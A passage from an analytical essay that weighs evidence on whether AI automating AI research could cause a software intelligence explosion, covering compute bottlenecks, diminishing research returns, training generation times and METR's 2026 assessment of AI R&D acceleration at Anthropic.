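Y = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, works through the same case and rounds the maximum speed-up in software progress to about 30 times, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. The table gives the pace of progress, relative to today's, for other values of ρ and other amounts of labour, keeping *a* at 0.5 and the chips fixed.

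| ρ | 2× labour | 10× | 100× | 1,000× | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no cap |
| −0.1 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

According to Davidson, economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which caps progress at between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. Researchers at Epoch AI had based their argument on an estimate of about −0.4 for American manufacturing. At that value, progress could never reach six times today's pace.

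The cap is also sensitive to a, which Davidson assumes is one half. If a company spends its money efficiently, a should equal computing's share of the research budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which suggests that a is closer to two-thirds. At ρ = −0.2, raising a from one half to two-thirds lowers the cap from 32 to about 7.6 (1.5^5).

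### Four companies and two answers

Washing machine factories may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from AI companies themselves. They compiled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When computing gets cheaper relative to staff, a company will buy more of it per employee, and σ measures how strongly it responds:

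ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant,

where w is the wage and r the price of computing. If wages double relative to computing and the company more than doubles its computing per employee, the two are substitutes. A smaller response makes them complements.

Using plain computing power, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes researchers and computing power strong substitutes and removes the cap. When they replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

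The same purchases support both answers. Over the decade, the price of a calculation fell steeply compared with wages, and companies bought far more calculations per employee, as they would if computing could replace people. But the largest models grew even faster than computing got cheaper, so an experiment at that size became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies kept paying for such experiments instead of replacing them with staff, which is what we would expect if computing and researchers were complements. Which answer is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

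Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the estimate reflects only how headcount moved with prices. The first estimate is sensitive to how the price of computing is calculated. When they used a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just within the range for complements. With a at 0.5, that would put the cap above 300.

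Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. Some newer work does not address the question. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli models only the chips that run AI researchers and says the model can't show when a shortage of chips for experiments would prevent an explosion.

### Is it the right formula?

Davidson gives many reasons to distrust the economists' values of ρ. One is that the studies behind them typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two. In the table, the predictions for ρ = 0 and ρ = −0.4 differ by about 2% with twice the labour, which no study of real companies could reliably detect. With a thousand times the labour, they differ by a factor of more than six. The true value of ρ could be higher or lower than the estimates, so this uncertainty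 doesn't favour either side.

Studies that cover longer periods tend to find values closer to zero. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that businesses eventually reorganise around whatever is plentiful. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks. A sceptic can reply that these researchers would have to find out whether the new way of working was any good, which might also take experiments.

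The economists' data also cover only increases in the number of workers, while AI researchers could be better and faster too. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed what would happen if every employee were as good as the company's best. The median guess was that progress would be six times as fast, which would already reach the cap implied by the manufacturing estimate. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but Davidson finds any cap below 10 implausible after talking to AI researchers about what unlimited labour could do, such as designing better experiments and stopping hopeless ones early. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could simply accept a low cap.

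Davidson adds that there are several routes to better AI, and it is enough for one of them to avoid the shortage of chips. Improving scaffolds, for instance, takes little computing. But the routes that need little computing may produce only limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a kernel already running at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed. Amdahl's law also limits what a company gains by improving only one part of training.

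The most important objection is that research needs experiments, and chips are only a means to run them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. K therefore grows during the explosion even if nobody buys more chips. The sceptic replies that the same efficiency gains make the largest models more capable, so the experiments that matter become more demanding at the same rate. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the two effects cancel exactly.

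Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run fell, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips. This is a good point, but the number of researchers also grew over that period, and some of the improvement may have come from the larger training runs themselves. A company could also stop enlarging its best models for a while and use the efficiency gains to run more experiments, if it can learn enough from models of that size.

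Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. On that view, a shortage of chips would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion but could well stop it later. The table suggests that the shortage might matter slightly more early on, because with a thousand times the labour, the results at the two ends of that range already differ threefold. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

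### Do small experiments predict large ones?

If experiments on small models reliably showed what works on large ones, much of the shortage of computing power would disappear. Researchers have long hoped to use scaling laws for this, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and the amount of data it trains on. But the two most influential studies of scaling laws reached different conclusions about whether size should grow much faster than data, and later work traced the difference to choices of method that mainly affect small models.

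In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute small models' failure to predict the performance of larger ones to poor tuning. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the predictions on a model with 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best possible result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

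This suits AI agents doing research. The smallest models train in under an hour on one chip, so 256 attempts would take less than 11 days, and an agent won't lose patience after 16 as a human researcher might. As a demonstration, Lourie and colleagues examined where to put the layers that keep a network's internal values in a steady range, a question that researchers had spent years on. Their small experiments suggested that placing these layers before each main step, an arrangement called pre-normalisation, works better as models grow.

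Still, their test model was only about eight times the size of the largest one they had used to fit the law, and far smaller than frontier models. They warn that small errors compound in exact predictions, and recommend using small models to understand how a design behaves as it grows. Their method also covers only changes to the model, with the data held fixed, so research on better data probably needs other techniques.

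Some ideas may look unimpressive in any small experiment, however well tuned. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the benefit of new algorithms depends heavily on scale. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the paper's estimates as an efficiency gain of 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year for frontier models. Over five years, that is a gain of about 8 times for small models and nearly 100 times for frontier models. A researcher who tested such ideas only on small models might have discarded some of the best ones.

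The same finding suggests that progress in algorithms will slow if companies stop enlarging their training runs. The usual assumption is that capability C equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, so that better algorithms always help. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with a deliberately extreme alternative,

C = min(A, T) × T.

In this case, once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until T grows, and a fixed stock of chips would rule out an explosion, however many AI researchers there were. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

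Better prediction from small runs would raise the cap without removing it. If researchers could learn as much from a run with a thousandth of the computing power as from a full-sized one, a company could do a thousand times as many experiments, and the cap would rise a thousandfold. That leaves room for an enormous acceleration. But Whitfill and Wu note that any fixed ratio between the two sizes leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged. To change them, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller runs.

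### Waiting for the next model

Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for a training run to finish before the new model can help build the next one. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term "generation time" for how long each round of this cycle takes, and argues that most mathematical models of self-improvement neglect it.

Many of those models treat progress as continuous. If a system's capability A grows at the rate dA/dt = A² from a starting value of 1, then A = 1/(1 − t), which has a vertical asymptote: it approaches infinity as time t approaches 1. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally, but it indicates growth that keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

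Suppose instead that each new model takes one unit of time to build, so A grows by A² in a single step at the end of each unit. Starting at 1, A becomes 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This is very fast growth, but only a limited number of generations fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. A fixed generation time therefore rules out a vertical asymptote, however large the improvements become.

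Progress reaches a vertical asymptote only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. If the second takes half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote. When generation times shrink fast enough, even a fixed improvement in each generation is enough to produce an asymptote.

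Forethought thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as inventing a successor to today's chipmaking technology, take decades. Better pretraining, the long first stage that produces a base model, takes months. An agent can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but there is a limit to how much a better scaffold alone can improve it.

A minimum training time can still allow very fast growth. If each generation doubles capability, and the time per generation falls from six months to one and stays there, annual growth rises from fourfold to 4,096-fold. Forethought thinks something like this is plausible. It expects growth to speed up as machines replace the slow human steps, settle at a much faster steady rate, and finally level off as capability approaches some maximum. A sceptic who relies on training time therefore needs training to keep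 taking months rather than weeks, and each generation to bring fairly modest gains.

The height of the floor depends partly on whether companies use better algorithms to train stronger models or to train equally strong ones sooner. If algorithms need a third as much computing each year as the year before, a run that takes three months today could take one month next year. Companies have mostly preferred stronger models, and the computing used for training has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010. Shorter training runs may become more attractive once each model can do much of the work of developing the next.

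### More chips raise the cap

The supply of AI chips is growing quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips arrive in large numbers.

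In the formula, the cap is proportional to the number of chips. If the computing power for experiments also grew 2.5-fold a year, a cap of 32 today would become 80 in a year and 200 in two. So a person who expects fast progress can fairly say that the limit keeps rising. But anyone who says this concedes a good deal to the sceptic, because once researchers are plentiful, research can speed up only as fast as chips arrive, which depends on factories and power stations. A software intelligence explosion is supposed to happen without more chips. And if companies enlarge their best models as fast as their stock of chips, the number of frontier-sized experiments they can run doesn't rise.

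One company's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if the company takes a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than that of the industry as a whole, and Anthropic's was probably growing even faster. This can't go on indefinitely. If a company started with a tenth of the world's AI computing power and grew fourfold a year while the world's total grew 2.6-fold, it would own all of it in a little over five years.

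Companies can also move chips between uses. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The starting share must have been tiny, but OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments, so it evidently thought more AI labour was still worth having.

The value of ρ depends on how research works, so it can't be settled by forecasting chip sales. AI might change it by inventing methods that need fewer experiments, or by running into problems that only large experiments can solve. The premise that computing power is scarce is therefore more durable than premises about prices. Scarcity is a much better argument against endless acceleration than against a large one. With ten times the labour, research moves about three times as fast for every value of ρ in Davidson's range,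 and the supply of chips makes a big difference only later.

### Speedup, scale and generation time

The most direct test is to measure how much software progress speeds up at a company whose experiment compute per human researcher stays flat. Only the companies can measure this, none has published a figure, and the leading ones don't meet the condition. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year while, according to figures Tadepalli cites, its staff grew about 2.3-fold, so computing per employee rose about 1.7-fold a year. The usual form of the premise fails if progress under flat computing is more than six times as fast as it was before the company had agents, because that exceeds the cap from manufacturing.

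Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and computing, with AI agents in place of extra staff, or ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing or both. But a doubling would reveal almost nothing about ρ. It would be better to give some teams a hundred times the labour, because they would then be predicted to achieve about 4 times as much if ρ is −0.4 and about 10 times as much if ρ is 0.

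Another thing to watch is how small an experiment can be and still predict results at the frontier. The latest public evidence, from Lourie and colleagues, covers only predictions from models with 34 million weights to models with 268 million. The premise would be hard to defend if researchers could use runs with a ten-thousandth of a frontier model's training compute to pick the better of two new methods at least nine times in ten. A company that divided its computing as OpenAI did in 2024 could then run 90,000 informative experiments for every final training run, and would probably run short of good ideas before chips. Academic groups can test such predictions across smaller gaps in scale, but only the companies can check them against frontier models.

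For training time, the number to follow is the interval between newly pretrained models, where each helps to build the next. No company reports this interval, and release dates are a poor substitute because a new version may only add further training to an old base model. A reasonable threshold is one month. With a new generation every six months, each would have to improve on the last by a factor of 316 to reach Davidson's 100,000-fold gain in a year. With a new generation every month, a factor of 2.6 would be enough, slightly less than algorithms have recently gained in a year. Forethought proposes that governments consider requiring frontier companies to report their generation times separately for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

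## Diminishing returns to research

A sceptic can argue that each improvement will be harder to find than the last, because researchers take the easy ideas first. If the work needed for the next improvement grows faster than the ability of a company's AI agents to do it, self-improvement slows down, even if the agents are cheap, have good judgement and wide access, and never run short of chips. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is an early statement of this view.

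The premise that research has diminishing returns is the most likely to last, because it doesn't depend on a price, a company's policy or the weaknesses of any particular model. Returns must also diminish eventually, because a fixed stock of chips can do only so much however good the software gets. People dispute whether the self-improvement loop fades at once or only after AI has become vastly more capable.

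### A threshold at r = 1

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the arithmetic in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and the third doubling can be faster still. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the work per doubling more than doubles each time.

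The returns to research, r, are the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Let R be all the research done so far and S the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do, with both equal to 1 at the start. Then

S = R^r.

To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. If AI does all the research, twice the software also means twice as much research per month. Each doubling therefore takes

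2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. This factor is below 1, and progress speeds up, when r is above 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Software after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 13 times better |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 46 times better |
| 1 | 1.00 | 4,096 times better |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | no limit after about 9 months |
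| 2 | 0.71 | no limit after about 3.4 months |

The formula eventually stops applying in the last two rows, because r has to fall as software approaches its physical limits. The row for 0.7 is more surprising, because software still improves 46-fold in the first year and fourfold in the second, even though the feedback loop is fading. Eth and Davidson think the first year's progress might roughly match the present pace of AI progress from software, chips and spending combined, but it would start from AI that could already do all AI research. So a sceptic can be right about diminishing returns and still see very large changes. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the explosion is the right thing to argue about.

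### How much harder do ideas get?

Economists have good evidence that ideas get harder to find. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors and found, as Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, that steady progress takes ever more research effort. Across the economy, output per person grew at a roughly constant rate over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially.

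But this evidence doesn't show that a self-improvement loop would fade. The standard model, by the economist Chad Jones, is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β),

where A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ a constant. Forethought's paper on the dynamics of intelligence explosions calls β the fishing-out effect, since a larger β means that the remaining ideas are harder to find. The exponent λ allows for researchers stepping on one another's toes, and is below 1 when doubling their number less than doubles their output. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L grows in proportion to A, and technology grows at a rate proportional to A^(1 + λ − β). Growth speeds up when λ is greater than β, and r in this notation is λ/β.

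Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above 0, but the loop fades only if β is greater than λ. Computer chips are a standard example of rising research effort. Davidson has estimated that r was about 7 for computing hardware historically and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though both figures may be somewhat too high. With λ at 1, an r of 5 means that β is only 0.2. Each improvement in chips was harder to find than the last, but not nearly hard enough to have stopped a loop in which better chips did the designing.

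Sceptics may have a stronger argument about λ. Lambert argues that copies of one model tend to come up with the same solutions, which would make λ lower for AI than for people. If β is 0.8, reducing λ from 1 to 0.6 lowers r from 1.25 to 0.75, so self-improvement fades instead of accelerating, even though ideas are no harder to find.

### Estimates for software

When software and cumulative research both grow steadily, r is software's growth rate divided by research's growth rate. From 2012 to 2022, the efficiency of image recognition algorithms doubled about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this with the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning under constraints), 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs,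 and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to the estimate from image recognition, then adjust it because it covers only the efficiency of training. Better scaffolds and faster inference multiply those gains, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Software also gains new abilities, which might raise r by another factor of two. This gives a range for r of roughly 1 to 4.

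They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 because an explosion driven by software alone would have to happen without more chips. In the past, growing computing power let researchers run more experiments and try algorithms at new scales, where nobody had yet tried the easy ideas. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would soon use up the easy ideas at the scales those chips allowed.

The final range is centred on the threshold. At one end each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the other it takes 29% less time. Each adjustment is a judgement about a factor of up to two, and any one of them could move r across the threshold, so the data on image recognition are less conclusive than they seem. Eth and Davidson consider an explosion "at least decently likely" if AI automates all AI research and chips are held fixed, but say they can't be confident either way. Ho and Whitfill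 reached a similar view in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, finding suggestive but highly uncertain evidence for increasing returns, based on weak data and badly specified models.

### A loop five to ten times too weak

Naam draws a firmer conclusion. In the September 2026 essay, Naam estimates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". The essay's chart of the loop's strength cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the strength is a product of three numbers:

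r × (research effort gained per point of capability) × (points of capability gained as software improves).

If the product is above 1, AI progress speeds up even when people add no more staff or chips. Capability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

In their own rough calculation with this model, Cunningham and colleagues put r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency was tripling each year while staff and chips were each growing about threefold. Judging by how scores have risen with training compute, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points at least double the research effort, so each point must raise effort by at least about 15%.

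One estimate of how close AI is to this uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude's score had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when the evidence didn't clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. On these figures, the loop would need to be about 1.8 times stronger to reach that point.

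Naam's estimate is therefore roughly three to six times more pessimistic than theirs. If it is right and the other two numbers stay the same, a point of capability adds only 1.5–3% to research effort, and 16 points make research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. The estimate is a defensible reading of the evidence, since Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

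The evidence is stronger for some of the three numbers than for others. The value of a doubling in points comes from many models over several years, and r rests mainly on estimates made in 2024 or earlier. Research effort per point describes how useful today's AI is to today's researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence about it. It is also the number most likely to rise, since they point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

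Two researchers who worked on the paper, writing for METR (2026), call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. Naam also wants better data and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

### Today's loop and a fully automated one

Naam is measuring something different from Eth and Davidson. If s is the number of times research effort doubles for each doubling of software, the strength of the loop is r × s. Eth and Davidson describe a future in which AI does all the research, so doubling the software doubles the effort and s is 1. Naam describes the present, when people still do much of the work and better software gives them limited help. If r is 1, Naam's estimate puts s between 0.1 and 0.2, while the survey of Anthropic's engineers would put it at about 0.56.

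Eth and Davidson put r between 0.5 and 2, and the model Naam cites uses 1, so the two sides may hardly disagree about it. If r is 1, raising s from Naam's value to 1 would make the loop 5 to 10 times stronger, which is exactly the shortfall Naam reports. Much of the shortfall may therefore just reflect how little of the research AI does so far. Naam could be right about 2026, and Eth and Davidson about a later year. Until then, the sceptic's case rests on AI's weak judgement and trouble with long projects, and diminishing returns contribute less to it than the estimate suggests.

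Even full automation might not bring s all the way to 1, because research also needs experiments. Take the formula from the discussion of computing power with equal weights on labour and chips and ρ at 0. Doubling AI labour then raises research output by a factor of only 1.41, so s is 0.5 and r has to exceed 2. If better software also makes the useful experiments cheaper at the same rate, s returns to 1. (Eth and Davidson allow for this problem by lowering r, so anyone who uses their final range should not lower s for the same reason.)

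Even if each improvement in AI does little to speed up the next, AI could still progress quickly while staff, chips and spending keep growing. Naam expects it to improve incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

### What could change r

Researchers could run out of easy gains. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of algorithms across computer science that measured efficiency gains on problems with very large datasets. Close to half of the algorithm families had seen essentially no gain over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency in under a year on average. Some kinds of AI software may turn out like the first group. Cunningham and colleagues note that agents optimising an algorithm on their own may reach diminishing returns quickly.

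Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how a loop could start strongly and then fade. Burtsev compares the gain in research productivity that comes back from better AI with the rate at which further progress gets harder. The ratio works like k in the chain reaction, and amounts to r × s. In one version, x measures how far research has moved from today's level, at 0, towards the limit of current methods, at 1. The difficulty rises as

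2 / (1 − x).

If the gain were a constant 5, the loop would amplify itself until x reached 0.6 and then begin to die away. Burtsev chose these difficulty values as an illustration. A new research method could move the limit outwards and restart the loop, so an r measured under today's methods might not apply under new ones.

Nobody knows how far away the limit is. Eth and Davidson argue that it probably isn't just above human ability, since humans are merely the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science. They also expect the first AI able to automate AI research to use far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests plenty of room for improvement.

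AI might also find easy gains that people have passed over. Estimates of r are based on research by humans, who have limited time and patience. Agents could tune every method thoroughly, look for bugs in every experiment, or revisit old ideas that were too tedious to test properly. This would raise r for a while, but these gains would run out too.

In Burtsev's model, the exchange of ideas between companies can also give a whole industry a self-amplifying loop when no single company has one. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Neither company's own loop sustains itself, but together they produce 1.1 new improvements for each old one. Secrecy would weaken the industry's loop by reducing this exchange.

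Improvements will probably keep getting harder to find, and r must eventually fall to zero on a fixed stock of chips. But the argument for slow self-improvement depends on r × s being below 1 around the time AI takes over the research, and no economic law guarantees that it will be.

### Yield and doubling times

The first thing to track is how much software improves for each unit of research input over successive years, which gives r. The latest value is about 1, but it depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. If research input triples each year, r is 0.37 when algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, the estimate for small models, and 2.1 when they improve tenfold a year, a 2026 estimate for all kinds of AI software together. The premise fails if r for language models stays above 2 for three years in a row, because the loop could then accelerate even if a shortage of chips held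 s to 0.5.

AI companies can measure r best, and they should count their agents' work as research input. If a company counted only its staff's work, r would appear to rise as agents took over. Outsiders can use released models to estimate how fast algorithms improve, but Cunningham and colleagues say that figures for training compute have been uncertain since 2024. They ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing and how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI.

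The other measurement is whether software's doubling time shortens once the effect of growth in chips is removed. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose plotting the speed of improvement against the level of capability, both on logarithmic scales. A slope that stays above 1 means runaway growth. But benchmark scores also rise when companies buy more chips, so a steep slope in public data wouldn't show that software was responsible. A company could better isolate software's effect by giving one research team a fixed set of chips and recording how much computing its latest methods need to train a model to the same standard.

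No company has published such a record. The nearest public figure is Epoch AI's estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. If r were 1.2 and AI did all the research, successive doublings might take 8, 7.1, 6.4 and 5.7 months. All of these fall inside the interval, so one short doubling proves little. A reasonable threshold would be a fourth consecutive doubling that takes less than three-quarters as long as the first, with the team's chips and human staff held constant. Only the companies can run this test at the frontier, though academic groups could try it with small models and a fixed budget.

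## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

In the autumn of 2026, METR, an outside organization with access to Anthropic, found that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. If that is right, the obstacles described so far are not severe enough to keep AI from helping with research. But the estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic kept most of the best evidence out of the published version of the findings.

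### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens. The team saw scores for unreleased models but, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), did not request or receive access to the models themselves.

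Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

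The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. To put many benchmarks on one scale, METR also had to assume how the difficulty of their tasks is distributed. Brinsa reports that other assumptions gave values from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

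When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

One researcher said in an interview that trying out an idea used to take a day or two of programming, so some experiments never happened. With AI's help, people now test many more ideas. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". So Anthropic appears to have sped up while people were still directing the research.

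### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and say where a redaction mattered.

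Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, neither scarce computing power nor diminishing returns will stop the acceleration before late 2027. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so readers can't see how close Anthropic is to running short of chips for experiments, or whether its improvements are taking more work than they did a year ago.

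Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason is plausible, since competitors would value a list of what speeds up research at a leading laboratory, but the same reason could justify withholding almost anything that would settle the argument over self-improvement.

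Bot Mutiny lists other ways in which METR's position was awkward. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers have to trust METR's judgement much more than they would if they could see the data, though none of this suggests that METR got the answer wrong.

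### A jump or a steeper climb

Even without redactions, a chart of benchmark scores wouldn't show why the scores rose. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which scored far above its earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses the possibility that Mythos scored higher simply because it was bigger than Anthropic's trend in computing power would have predicted. In that case, progress would have jumped once and might return to its old pace.

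METR had data that outsiders lacked, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It also had scores for newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could fairly have argued that Mythos was a one-time jump, but that the unreleased models rule this out because their scores continue the steeper trend.

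The two explanations can be combined. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart several ways and found that the data also fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, which is still a large acceleration but less than 1.9. METR's steeper line covers only a year and a few models, so the published scores aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities with much confidence.

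The index is also limited to tasks that people can specify clearly and grade, and METR says the link to wider abilities is uncertain. Its benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the best models' scores depend on fewer and fewer unsolved tasks. If those tasks happen to be unusually easy or hard for Anthropic's newest models, the slope changes.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

METR guesses AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share.

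If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI is therefore making progress about 1.7 times (2 / 1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be. If the rate has instead risen to the estimated 1.4 times the old one, with AI still supplying 80% of the increase, AI is making progress about 1.3 times as fast.

This helps clarify a dispute over an earlier statement by Anthropic. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes this as a comparison with research done without AI. By that definition, METR's figures are also below 2.

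The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall acceleration above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

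Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of 2 in its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets the threshold when progress is, or is expected to be, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, while Anthropic states in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

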